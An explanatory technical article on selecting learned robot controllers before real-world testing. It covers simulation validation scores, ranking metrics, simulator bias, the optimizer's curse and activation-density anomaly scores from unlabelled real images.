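# Choosing among learned controllers by combining simulated validation scores with real-world uncertainty signals

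## The problem of choosing a controller before it has run in the real world

A learned controller, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a function that turns observations into actions. Training, instead of a programmer's rules, determines how it does this. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the joint angles, and the action might be a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. After the arm moves, the camera takes another image and the controller uses the new observation to choose the next action.

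Teams often train learned controllers in simulation, where mistakes can't damage hardware, and then move them to a real machine. Training produces many controllers, and the team has to choose one. The direct way to choose is to run every candidate on the hardware and count the successes, but this is slow. In a study of a robot arm that grasps and lifts a small cube, *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) reports that evaluating a single controller took 60 to 75 minutes of robot time.

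### Where the candidates come from

Training starts from random numbers, so the same program with a different random seed yields a different controller. Each run also saves snapshots at intervals, called checkpoints, and the team could deploy any of them. The team also chooses settings, such as how fast the network learns, how much data it takes in at each step, and how heavily it discounts later rewards. Each of these choices multiplies the number of candidates. Leibovich and colleagues trained under 20 settings with three seeds each, which makes 60 controllers, and they remark that hundreds are not uncommon. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), whose method *RACE* chooses among checkpoints, saved 12 checkpoints from each of ten seeds, for a total of 120 controllers for every simulated task.

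The highest training reward is a weak basis for choosing a checkpoint. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) shows why, using a walking controller trained for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. With one seed, the reward peaked near iteration 3,000, dipped, recovered, and then fluctuated within a band until iteration 20,000, so thousands of iterations produced controllers with similar rewards. Khor and Weng write that, in practice, people try a few of these controllers on the robot and keep one that works, which the paper calls cherry-picking.

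Controllers that learn by imitating human demonstrations have no reward to compare, so teams compare prediction error, which is how far a controller's actions lie from a person's actions on recordings not used in training. Kim and colleagues illustrate a flaw in this measure with two imaginary controllers. One copies the demonstrator almost perfectly but makes a single large error and breaks a cup, while the other is slightly off at many steps but finishes the task. The controller that breaks the cup gets the better score because averaging over all steps dilutes its one large error. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes training and test losses as no indication of success, and evaluation as one of the biggest bottlenecks in training controllers for real robots. The winning team at a 2026 robotics competition still deployed the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on held-out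 recordings, while conceding that this number does not perfectly predict success on the robot (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *How to Better Train VLAs*, 2026).

### Simulation, and what it leaves out

A simulation approximates how the world changes when the robot acts and what the robot's sensors would register. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), notes that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and that a simulated experiment can be repeated more exactly than a physical one. However, most simulators treat robot links as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between objects to simple formulas, and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. A controller can score very well in simulation by exploiting the resulting errors.

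The survey separates the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's performance in the two. If J(π) is the expected performance of controller π, the performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Here, "sim-to-real gap" means the performance gap. When choosing a controller, the size of this gap matters less than how much it varies between controllers. If every controller scored 20 points lower in the real environment, the simulated ranking would still hold. But if one controller drops from 90 percent to 40 and another from 80 to 70, the ranking reverses.

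Domain randomization is the most common attempt to narrow the gap. Instead of training in one simulated scene, the team trains in a great many, with appearance or physics varied at random, so that reality may look like one more variation. Leibovich and colleagues state the underlying hypothesis formally. Let φ denote everything that can vary between environments, let P_DR(φ) be the distribution from which training draws, and let φ_real describe the real world. The hypothesis is that P_DR(φ_real) > 0: the real world is among the environments that training could have drawn. (For continuous quantities the condition becomes a positive probability for a small region around φ_real in which performance hardly changes.)

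*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. The grasping study used only visual randomization. Its settings differed in whether they replaced an object's texture completely or perturbed it slightly, and in whether they drew a new scene at every simulation step or once per attempt. Visual randomization does not address errors in the physics. Dynamics randomization is also limited, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out, because it varies only the parameters of one physics engine, whose structural assumptions may be wrong. For example, changing the friction in an engine that simulates only rigid bodies will not make it simulate soft ones.

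Randomization also adds to the choices because it has settings of its own. Nobody knows in advance which settings suit a given task, so teams adjust them by testing on the robot, which they had hoped to avoid.

### Three kinds of evidence and their costs

Simulated performance is the easiest evidence to gather. A team runs each controller in simulated environments held out from training and records a validation score, such as the fraction of attempts that succeed. Leibovich and colleagues used 2,000 simulated episodes for each score. These tests don't require running a robot, and covering a wider range of conditions takes only more computing. However, the score measures success only in the simulator.

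Collecting real observations without outcomes takes a little robot time, and only has to be done once. In the grasping study, a scripted routine performed 64 grasps on the real arm while the camera recorded 704 observations. Smaller sets of 100 observations, or of only the 64 opening ones, worked about as well. The team then fed the same recordings to all 60 networks without running any of them on the robot, and a 61st network would have needed no new recording. This produces an uncertainty signal, which is a measurement on real data that is meant to show where a controller is unreliable, made without knowing whether the controller would succeed. One example is an anomaly score, which measures how unlike a controller's training data an observation is. Kim and colleagues also reuse one fixed set of recordings for every candidate, though theirs contain somewhat more information because their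 method needs successful runs and the actions taken in them.

Real trials, in which a controller runs on the machine and someone records success or failure, are the only direct evidence of how well it works. The time they take grows with every candidate. Leibovich and colleagues gave each controller 49 attempts, one for each position of the cube on a seven-by-seven grid. This took 60 to 75 minutes per controller, so one round of testing for 60 controllers takes 60 to 75 hours, and the study's two full rounds took about 130. One round for 300 controllers would take at least 300 hours. The testing was worthwhile because success rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent. Kim and colleagues needed 1,800 runs on a real arm to check their rankings of 60 checkpoints.

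Even this evidence is noisy at the usual number of runs. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) say that 20 to 30 hardware runs per controller is common, and warn that luck can reverse the order of two controllers that perform similarly. By a rough calculation, if two controllers truly succeed 50 and 40 percent of the time and each gets 25 runs, the worse one will finish ahead about one time in five.

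### Choosing once and choosing continually

Choosing which controller to deploy before work begins requires one number per controller that summarizes how well it will perform across all the situations the task will bring. A robot with several controllers must also choose, during operation, which one should act on the current camera image. It may be better to stop altogether, a question that *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses for imitation learning under shifted dynamics.

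An anomaly score can help a team choose a controller before deployment or help a robot decide which controller to trust during operation. The team averages the score over a whole set of recordings, while the robot has to act on a single frame or a short run of frames. The controller with the best average may still be the wrong one to trust under an unusual lamp, and a score that detects such moments well may not rank controllers correctly overall. Evidence that the score works for one use is therefore only weak evidence that it works for the other. What follows is mainly about the choice before deployment.

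### How to score a ranking

To test a selection method, researchers have to run all the candidate controllers on the real robot and compare the method's ranking with the real one. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) says that its simulator has to preserve which controller is better than which, but need not reproduce each success rate. Researchers commonly use four measures to evaluate selection methods.

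Spearman's rank correlation compares each controller's place in the two rankings. If d is the difference between the two places and n the number of controllers, then, without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the number of controller pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. When Khor and Weng compared 13 walking controllers on the real humanoid, the ranking by training reward had a negative Spearman correlation with the real ranking, and the ranking from a separate simulated test had one below 0.25.

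Both coefficients depend only on rank positions, so swapping two nearly equal controllers counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to correct this. Each controller's violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any rival that the predicted ranking places on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is no such rival. MMRV is the average of these violations over all controllers, and lower values are better.

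Selection regret measures only how good the method's top choice is. It is the real success rate of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the method picked. Kim and colleagues also divide it by the difference in success rate between the best and worst candidates, to make tasks of different difficulty comparable.

Take five controllers, A to E, with true success rates of 90, 50, 40, 30 and 10 percent.

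| Predicted order | Spearman | Kendall | MMRV | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| B, A, C, D, E (top two swapped) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16 points | 40 points |
| A, B, C, E, D (bottom two swapped) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 points | 0 points |
| A, E, D, C, B (all but the top reversed) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 26 points | 0 points |

Each swap moves two controllers by one place, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 in both cases. But swapping the top two means deploying B instead of A, which loses 40 points, while swapping the bottom two loses nothing. Picking one of the five at random would lose 46 points on average, so a ranking with a correlation of 0.9 can be barely better than random choice for deciding which controller to deploy. MMRV does distinguish the swaps, at 16 points for the top two and 8 for the bottom two. It still can't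 replace regret, because the ranking in the last row has the worst MMRV in the table and yet puts the best controller first.

Which measure matters most depends on what the team does next. If it deploys the top candidate untested, that measure is regret. If it can run real trials on a few finalists, the best controller only has to be among them. For this case, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines regret at k as the gap between the best candidate overall and the best among the top k. With the top two swapped, regret at 2 is zero, and a short hardware test would very probably find A. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports rank correlation and regret at k to assess the shortlist, and plain regret to assess the final choice.

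Simulation sometimes ranks the wrong controller first when the difference in real performance is small. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two controllers across nine combinations of scene and task, and simulation ranked the better one first in eight. In the ninth, the first controller succeeded 40 percent of the time in the real world and 37.5 percent in simulation, while the second succeeded 35 percent of the time in the real world and 73.75 percent in simulation. Simulation overestimated the second controller by almost 39 percentage points, but choosing it would have lowered the real success rate by only 5.

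### Can unlabelled real data repair a simulated ranking?

Leibovich and colleagues asked whether a team can rank controllers without running them in the real world. Their approach relies on the hypothesis behind domain randomization, that a controller will perform well in the real world if it performs well in every environment its training could have drawn and the real world is one of those environments. The validation score gives evidence about the first condition. An anomaly score gives evidence about the second, because real images should be less anomalous for a controller whose training covered them. Neither score is enough by itself, because a controller can do well in simulation but have high anomaly scores on real images, or have low anomaly scores but grasp poorly. In their experiments, a score that combined the two usually ranked controllers better than either alone. More recent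 methods, among them *AnyRank* and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), combine simulation with some real trials instead.

In the five-controller example, suppose simulation ranks B above A, but A is better in the real world. Unlabelled real images can correct the ranking only if B's uncertainty on them exceeds A's by enough to outweigh B's lead in simulation. That could well happen if B depends on a texture that exists only in the simulator. But if B fails because real cubes slip more easily than simulated ones, a fixed set of photographs may produce similar uncertainty for both controllers, leaving B ranked above A.

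## When a simulated validation score ranks controllers correctly

A simulated ranking holds if every controller's score is wrong by the same amount, as noted earlier. To see how much unequal error it can tolerate, let b(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π) be the simulator's bias for controller π, so that a positive bias means the controller does better in simulation than in reality. For two controllers A and B, subtracting one bias from the other gives

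[J_sim(A) − J_sim(B)] − [J_real(A) − J_real(B)] = b(A) − b(B).

The left side is the error in the simulated comparison. The right side is the difference between the two biases, so any bias the controllers share cancels. If A is really better by g points, simulation ranks A first unless B's bias exceeds A's by g points or more.

Suppose three controllers succeed 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time in the real world, and a simulator scores them at 90, 80 and 70 percent. Every score is 30 points too high, but the ranking is correct. Now suppose controller A succeeds 62 percent of the time in the real world and controller B 60 percent, and another simulator scores A at 62 percent and B at 63. Its average error is only 1.5 points, but it ranks B above A.

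The same subtraction gives an upper limit on selection regret. Deploying the controller with the highest simulated score leads to a regret of at most that controller's bias minus the truly best controller's bias, because the best controller's simulated score can't be higher. In the second example, this limit is 3 points and the actual regret is 2.

### Why biases differ between controllers

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trace the bias to individual steps, where a simulator may give the wrong reward or move to the wrong next state. They combine the two errors into one number, the residual, which counts a wrong next state only by how much it changes the rewards the simulator predicts from there on. J_real(π) − J_sim(π) equals the average residual over the situations π meets and the actions it takes in the real environment, divided by 1 −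 γ, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the simulator's reward is 0.01 too high at every step, it overrates every controller by exactly 1, and the ranking doesn't change.

Biases can differ because the same simulator error affects one controller more than another. A cube that lands slightly off its mark has little effect on a controller that can grasp it again, but a large effect on one that can't. Biases can also differ because controllers get into different situations. If simulated cubes have too much friction, a controller that grips tightly gains almost nothing from the error, but one that grips loosely gets credit for lifts that would fail on a real cube.

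Ariq and Ahmad's bound has a term for each cause. Let c be an error pattern common to both controllers, let ε_A and ε_B be the most that each controller's residuals depart from it, and let span(c) be the difference between its largest and smallest values. Let TV(d_A, d_B) be the total variation distance between the situations and actions the two controllers meet, which is 0 if they meet the same ones equally often and 1 if they have none in common. Then

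error in the comparison ≤ (ε_A + ε_B + span(c) · TV(d_A, d_B)) / (1 − γ).

The bound suggests that checkpoints from one training run should be the easiest to rank, because they behave alike and visit similar situations. Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two standard control tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk. Each task had 45 controllers, from three training algorithms with three seeds each and five checkpoints per run. They trained neural networks to predict the physics and ranked the controllers by their performance inside this learned model. The "real" environment was also a physics simulator, so the experiment did not test transfer to a robot.

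The learned model ranked controllers well overall, with Kendall correlations of 0.96 on cheetah-run and 0.80 on walker-walk. The prediction about related controllers held on walker-walk, where the model ranked 4.4 percent of pairs from the same run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1 percent of pairs with different seeds. It did not hold on cheetah-run, where the error in a comparison, relative to the two controllers' separate errors, was slightly larger for pairs from the same run (0.67) than for pairs with different seeds (0.61). A team therefore can't assume that biases cancel just because its candidates are closely related.

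### A contact fault that changed the ranking

RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that its physics engine sometimes reported a deep overlap between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two were not touching. The engine then removed the false overlap in a single time step, which threw the object out. In one episode, the controller placed a can correctly in a basket, but the can then sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and the benchmark recorded a failure. They traced the fault to a fixed threshold in the collision code, and lowering the threshold removed nearly all of these ejections.

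They then ran five models in the original and the repaired engine, with 100 attempts each across five container tasks. They also ran the same models on a real robot, with 30 attempts each across three tasks.

| Model | Original engine | Repaired engine | Gain | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 9 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 12 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 13 | 21 of 30 |
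| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 4 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 11 | 10 of 30 |

The repair raised Spearman's correlation with the real robot's results from 0.40 to 0.97 because the fault had affected some models more than others. HyVLA gained 4 successes from the repair and LingBot-VLA gained 13, so HyVLA went from 8 successes ahead of LingBot-VLA to 1 behind. If the fault had lowered every model's count by 10 successes, the original engine would have ranked them as well as the repaired one.

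The 0.97 correlation is fragile, though. Zhou and colleagues later gave HyVLA 200 more attempts in the repaired engine, bringing its total to 290 successes out of 300, or 96.7 percent. That moves HyVLA ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to about 0.87. The real ranking is uncertain too, because neighbours among the top four differ by only one or two successes in 30. The robot and the simulator also ran different controllers, since Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on real demonstrations before the robot test. The comparison therefore tests whether simulation ranks the underlying models correctly, which is a looser test than whether it correctly ranks a fixed set of trained controllers.

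Correcting simulated contact doesn't always improve the ranking. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Zhou and colleagues compared eight models' simulated scores with their published real-world results and found a Spearman correlation of 0.81 both before and after correcting for ejections. X-VLA succeeded 15.8 percent of the time in simulation and 3.3 percent on the robot, while InternVLA-A1 succeeded 2.1 percent of the time in simulation and 7.2 percent on the robot. Ejections seldom decided an episode's outcome, so the disagreement must have come from something else.

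### Tests with the same controllers in both places

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five controllers on the same 45 arrangements of objects, running each controller on each arrangement once in simulation and once on a real SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm. Four of the controllers were learned from simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm and used one of the other four controllers, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

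| Controller | Successes in simulation | Successes on the arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 9 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

The two rankings are identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but the biases ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points. Galaxea 0.5 beat GR00T N1.7 by 13 successes on the arm and by only 5 in simulation. Simulation still ranked them correctly because the real gap was wide. At the bottom of the table, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 on the arm by one success, so one different outcome would have produced a tie. Hickok reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0, with a 95 percent interval reaching 17 points, and treats the result as evidence about order only.

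The unequal bias comes partly from an error in the simulated bin's weight. The real plastic bin was much lighter, so the arm could easily knock it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones.

The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* estimated success rates badly, with an average error of 31 percentage points, but it ranked the better of two controllers first in eight of nine comparisons. Random guessing would get at least eight of nine right about 2 percent of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. In the comparison it got wrong, the simulator's biases for the two controllers differed by 41 points, while their real success rates differed by 5. That real difference came from a single success, 8 out of 20 against 7 out of 20, so the simulation may have had the order right and the real trials may have had it wrong.

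*YUBI-Real2Sim* also shows that appearance alone can reverse a ranking. The study built each simulated background from camera footage, then cut a hole in the reconstructed ceiling and left the physics unchanged. On one task, the hole reduced one controller's successes from 15 to 1 out of 80 attempts and the other's from 14 to 9. The study also tested whether image-quality scores could identify the scenes whose rankings were unreliable. The best score classified 32 of 45 cases correctly, fewer than the 35 that would have been correct if every ranking had been assumed reliable.

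A simulator can also be a video model that generates the robot's next camera images from its actions. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight controllers this way in *RoboWorld*. They started each generated episode from the first images of a real episode in RoboArena, a large benchmark of real-robot evaluations, and had a vision-language model grade progress from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 generated episodes, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Pearson's coefficient compares the scores instead of the ranks. The correlation improved as they added episodes covering more tasks and scenes.

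A simulator whose results agree with the real robot's in one setting may not agree in another. SIMPLER, the simulator from Li and colleagues' 2024 study, was built to preserve rankings, but Hickok cites a later study of five controllers, with 1,115 real runs, in which the simulator's results agreed only weakly with the real robot's.

Most of these studies also compared models with different designs or training data, whose real success rates differed widely. Choosing among seeds and checkpoints is harder because their real success rates may be close. Khor and Weng studied checkpoints from the training of a walking controller and concluded that average reward in simulation does not effectively predict average reward on the robot. If all the candidates score close to 100 percent in simulation, the validation score can't separate them, and a team needs a harder simulated test. Leibovich and colleagues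 also tried such a test for grasping.

### How one weak controller inflates a correlation

Adding one very bad controller to a comparison can make a useless ranking look excellent. Badithela and colleagues report the average real-world progress of seven controllers on RoboArena. Six scored between 0.350 and 0.459, and the seventh, PG-Bin, scored 0.051. Without PG-Bin, the correlation between a video model's scores and the real results was 0.05, so the scores gave almost no information about which of the six were better.

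Now put PG-Bin back, and suppose that the video model also scores it far below the rest. Pearson's correlation depends on squared distances from the average, so one distant point can outweigh all the others. Let S be the sum of squared deviations among the six, which is about 0.0067. If d is PG-Bin's distance from their average, adding it contributes D = (6/7)d², or about 0.113. Assume for simplicity that the simulated scores have the same spread as the real ones. The new correlation is then

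(0.05 × S + D) / (S + D) ≈ 0.95.

So the correlation jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 although the scores are no better at choosing among the six serious candidates.

Rank correlations also inflate, but less, because they ignore how far behind the last controller is. Adding a correctly placed last controller to six whose Spearman correlation is zero raises the correlation to 0.375. In the RoboTwin comparison, StarVLA was last everywhere by a wide margin, and removing it lowers the original engine's correlation from 0.40 to −0.20. The repaired engine's correlation remains high, at 0.95, among the other four controllers.

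It would be worth recomputing any high correlation without the weakest controller, including *RoboWorld*'s 0.989, since its real reference is also RoboArena. RoboArena's ranking is itself uncertain. In one analysis of 5,106 real evaluations, Badithela and colleagues could not statistically separate the top five of the seven controllers. The leaderboard method still put those five in a definite order, so a simulator that reproduced the order exactly would be partly reproducing chance.

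### The optimizer's curse

Even when a simulated ranking is good overall, the top-ranked controller tends to be a good one whose simulated score is also too high. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which picking the highest of several uncertain estimates also selects for errors in a controller's favour. A larger pool gives more chances for such an error to be large.

Suppose, as an idealized model, that the true performance of n candidates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each simulated score is the true performance plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let r be the correlation between simulated and true performance, and let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for 8 draws and 2.07 for 32. On average, the best candidate is m(n)σ above the pool's mean, and the candidate with the highest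 simulated score is only r·m(n)σ above it. The expected regret is the difference, m(n)σ(1 − r), which grows with n whenever r is below 1.

With σ = 10 points and r = 0.8, going from 8 to 32 candidates raises the expected regret, the gap between the chosen controller and the best one trained, from 2.8 to 4.1 points. The amount by which the winner's simulated score overstates its true performance grows from 6.4 to 9.3 points. But the chosen controller's true performance also rises, from 11.4 to 16.6 points above the pool's mean. In this model, training more candidates is therefore worthwhile, but the team should trust the winning score less.

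Ariq and Ahmad looked for this effect by drawing 200 pools each of 8, 16 and 32 controllers from their set of 45. On walker-walk, the average normalized regret rose from 0.047 for pools of 8 to 0.083 for pools of 32. On cheetah-run, where the learned model's ranking was already nearly perfect, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The rise on walker-walk is weaker evidence than it would be if the pools were independent, because they all came from the same 45 controllers. A given controller appears in about 18 percent of the pools of 8 and 71 percent of the pools of 32, so a few overrated controllers could account for much of the increase.

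Running more simulated episodes reduces only the error due to chance. With 2,000 episodes, as in the grasping study, that error is about one percentage point for a success rate of 50 percent. The remaining error is mostly the simulator's bias, which recurs when the test is repeated in the same simulator.

Training creates a similar bias before anyone compares finished controllers. A training run searches for the parameters that perform best in a limited sample of simulated environments, and so it partly fits the peculiarities of that sample. Fabio Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate simulation optimization bias. If Ĵ_n(θ) is the average performance of parameters θ over n sampled environments, then

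E[max Ĵ_n(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ_n(θ)],

where both maxima are over θ. The left side is the score that training expects to reach on its own sample, and the right side is the best performance achievable across the whole distribution of environments. Testing in held-out environments exposes this overestimate, because training had no chance to fit them. It can't expose an error common to every environment the simulator produces, such as a wrong model of contact. Khor and Weng add that methods based on simulation optimization bias often assume that training has reached an optimal controller, which real training runs may not do.

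Ariq and Ahmad also trained controllers directly against a flawed learned model. They took ten controllers per task and trained each for 500 more steps inside the model, which they kept fixed. Average real returns fell by 22 on cheetah-run and 28 on walker-walk. These are large drops, since the original controllers' returns ranged from 40 to 116 and from 24 to 171, respectively. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so a team watching for suspiciously high simulated scores would not have noticed the decline.

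### Scoring controllers by their worst case

Since the simulator is wrong in unknown ways, a team might rank controllers by how badly they could do if reality differed somewhat from the simulation. Khor and Weng propose a score of this kind for choosing among checkpoints after training rewards have levelled off. They run a controller in simulation and record q(s), the share of time it spends in each state s. Let ψ(s) be the reward in that state. They then look for another distribution over states, ρ, that makes the average reward as low as possible without straying too far from q:

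minimize Σ ψ(s)ρ(s)

subject to Σ ρ(s) = 1, 0 ≤ ρ(s) ≤ 1, and Σ [ρ(s)²/q(s) − ρ(s)] ≤ k.

The last constraint limits how far ρ may deviate, so a larger k can make the worst case worse. The constraint's left side is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so that divergence also stays below k. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum, which becomes the controller's score.

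Khor and Weng tested walking controllers on a real humanoid with and without disturbances. They report that the worst-case score predicted real performance more reliably than direct estimates from the simulator. Their proof that the worst-case score always ranks controllers at least as well as the plain simulated average, and typically better, is invalid.

Its first step, the claim that changing q to ρ lowers the variance of the reward by moving weight from high rewards toward the mean, can fail when high rewards are common. If a controller succeeds 90 percent of the time in simulation and 70 percent in the worst case, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.21, because a success-or-failure outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). The second step, the claim that the worst-case average is closer to the real one, uses a bound based on variance and so depends on the first.

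For success rates, the method can't improve the ranking at all if every controller gets the same k. If a controller's simulated success rate is q, the constraint on a worst-case rate s reduces to (s − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ k, and the lowest rate allowed is

q − √(kq(1 − q)),

or zero if this is negative. The expression is positive when q > k/(1 + k). In that range √k is smaller than √(q/(1 − q)), and substituting this into the derivative shows that the score rises by more than half a point for every point of q. A controller with a higher simulated success rate therefore always has a higher worst-case score, as long as the score is above zero. With k = 0.1, rates of 90, 80 and 50 percent become about 81, 67 and 34, in the same order. Controllers below about 9 percent all get zero, so there the method loses distinctions that the plain score makes.

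The order can change when rewards take more than two values. The worst case is the average reward minus √k times the reward's standard deviation, as long as no state's probability would have to fall below zero. Suppose A averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and B averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With k = 0.1, A's score is 0.71 and B's is 0.75, so B moves ahead. This improves the ranking if uneven rewards in simulation are a sign of trouble on the robot. If A is actually better, the adjustment has reversed a correct ranking, even though according to the theorem it should not make the ranking less reliable. The humanoid results may mean that steadier controllers transfer better for walking, but other tasks would need separate tests.

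The worst-case score uses no real-world data. Using the same k for every controller means assuming that reality may differ from simulation by the same amount for each one. But a ranking goes wrong when the simulator's errors affect some controllers more than others. Using a larger k for the controllers most likely to do worse because of these errors could change the ranking even when it is based on plain success rates, but choosing those values requires some evidence of how each controller responds to real observations.

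## Measuring how unfamiliar real observations are to a controller

A controller's neural network provides some evidence of how it responds to real observations. The network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations. If photographs from the real camera produce activations like those from simulated images, the rest of the network receives the kind of input it handled in training. Leibovich and colleagues measure this similarity with a method adapted from image classification, which gives each controller a single number, called the activation-density score here.

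### How the activation-density score works

For each controller i, the team does the following:

1. Run the controller in simulation, with the same randomization settings as in its training.
2. Record the activations of one chosen layer for every simulated observation. Write h_i(o) for the activations that observation o produces.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture p_i to these activations. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, and the fit chooses their weights, centres and shapes to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.
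4. Feed a fixed set of N real observations through the network and record the same layer.
5. Average the logarithm of the mixture's density over the real observations.

In symbols, with K clouds that have weights w_k, centres μ_k and covariance matrices Σ_k,

r_i = (1/N) Σ_j log p_i(h_i(o_j)), where p_i(x) = Σ_k w_k · Normal(x; μ_k, Σ_k).

A higher r_i means the real observations look more familiar, so −r_i is an anomaly score. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

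Suppose the layer has only two units, and the simulated activations form two equally large, round clusters with a standard deviation of 1. Images of an empty gripper land around (0, 0), and images of a gripper holding the cube land around (6, 0). A mixture of two Gaussians fitted to these activations has a log-density of −2.53 at either centre. Three real photographs land at (0, 1), (6, −1) and (3, 0). The first two are each one standard deviation from a centre and score −3.03. The third falls between the clusters, where simulated images hardly ever land, and scores −6.34. The controller's score is the average, −4.13.

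A single Gaussian would handle this case badly because it has to stretch over both clusters. Its density is highest at the empty midpoint, at −2.99, compared with −3.44 at the cluster centres. Leibovich and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 clouds and five different layers, from the output of the image encoder to the fourth layer after it. The classification technique they started from combines several layers, with weights tuned on labelled anomalies. They had no such labels, because nobody knows in advance which real images will be anomalous for which controller, so they used one layer at a time.

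As with prediction error, averaging can hide a brief problem that decides whether the grasp succeeds. If the activations are unfamiliar only in the 64 frames out of 704 in which the gripper closes, a drop of 11 nats in those frames lowers the score by only 1 nat. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes this effect in robot runs, where a failing controller may look certain at most steps and show only a short spike of uncertainty as the failure begins. The paper proposes taking the maximum over short windows of time instead. Averaging can also give too much weight to a single extreme frame. A Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so one frame 30 standard deviations away lowers the average over 100 frames by 4.5 nats.

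### Collecting one set of real observations for every controller

The team runs the same photographs through each network and compares the resulting activations with that network's own mixture. One set of photographs can therefore serve every candidate, provided they all take the same kind of input.

The photographs should show situations that the controllers also encountered in simulation, because otherwise the score mixes unfamiliar appearance with unfamiliar behaviour. Leibovich and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that a robot can pass in several ways. If every recorded demonstration goes left, a controller that learned to go right will get a low score even if it handles real images well. The recordings therefore have to include all the routes. The researchers compared three ways of collecting the data.

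The expert protocol records complete demonstrations. In the grasping study, the scripted routine started from an eight-by-eight grid of cube positions and produced an average of 11 frames per grasp. These frames cover the whole task, but some may show states that a given controller never visits. The protocol also requires a person or program that can already do the task on the real robot.

The sparse-expert protocol keeps a random sample of those frames, here 100. This saves little robot time by itself, since someone still has to perform the task, but the results suggest that the method doesn't need complete trajectories. When Leibovich and colleagues drew different samples, the merged ranking's correlation with real performance barely changed, with a standard deviation between 0.0004 and 0.02.

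The initial protocol uses only the first frame of each attempt. This is the easiest option, because someone only has to place the cube and take a picture, and every controller has encountered such states in simulation. However, these frames can't show the gripper covering part of the cube, and they may be useless if the camera is mounted on the arm and the cube isn't in view yet.

First frames worked about as well as full demonstrations, even though they contain no information about physics because the robot hasn't touched anything yet. This suggests that the score mostly reflected the general look of the scene. The study also shaded the windows and used only artificial light, so a score from those photographs can't show which controller would work in afternoon sun.

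### Disagreement, spread and reconstruction error

Other uncertainty signals use the controller's actions, or a separate network trained on its images.

Ensemble disagreement compares several networks trained on the same data. If they choose different actions for the same image, the training data did not settle what to do there. The simplest version averages the distance between each pair of actions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, adapt the idea to controllers that start from random noise and move it step by step towards an action, following a learned velocity. At each step they compare the velocities v_i and v_j that two networks compute at the same point x_s, and average

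s/(1 − s) · ‖v_i(x_s, o) − v_j(x_s, o)‖²

over steps, pairs of networks and random starting points, where s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (action). Most of their experiments used only two networks, which they made by fine-tuning one pretrained model twice on reshuffled data.

Ensemble disagreement is difficult to use for choosing among controllers because every candidate needs its own ensemble. The three seeds of each setting in the grasping study could form one, but their average disagreement is a single number shared by all three. It might help to choose a setting, but it can't be used to choose which seed to deploy.

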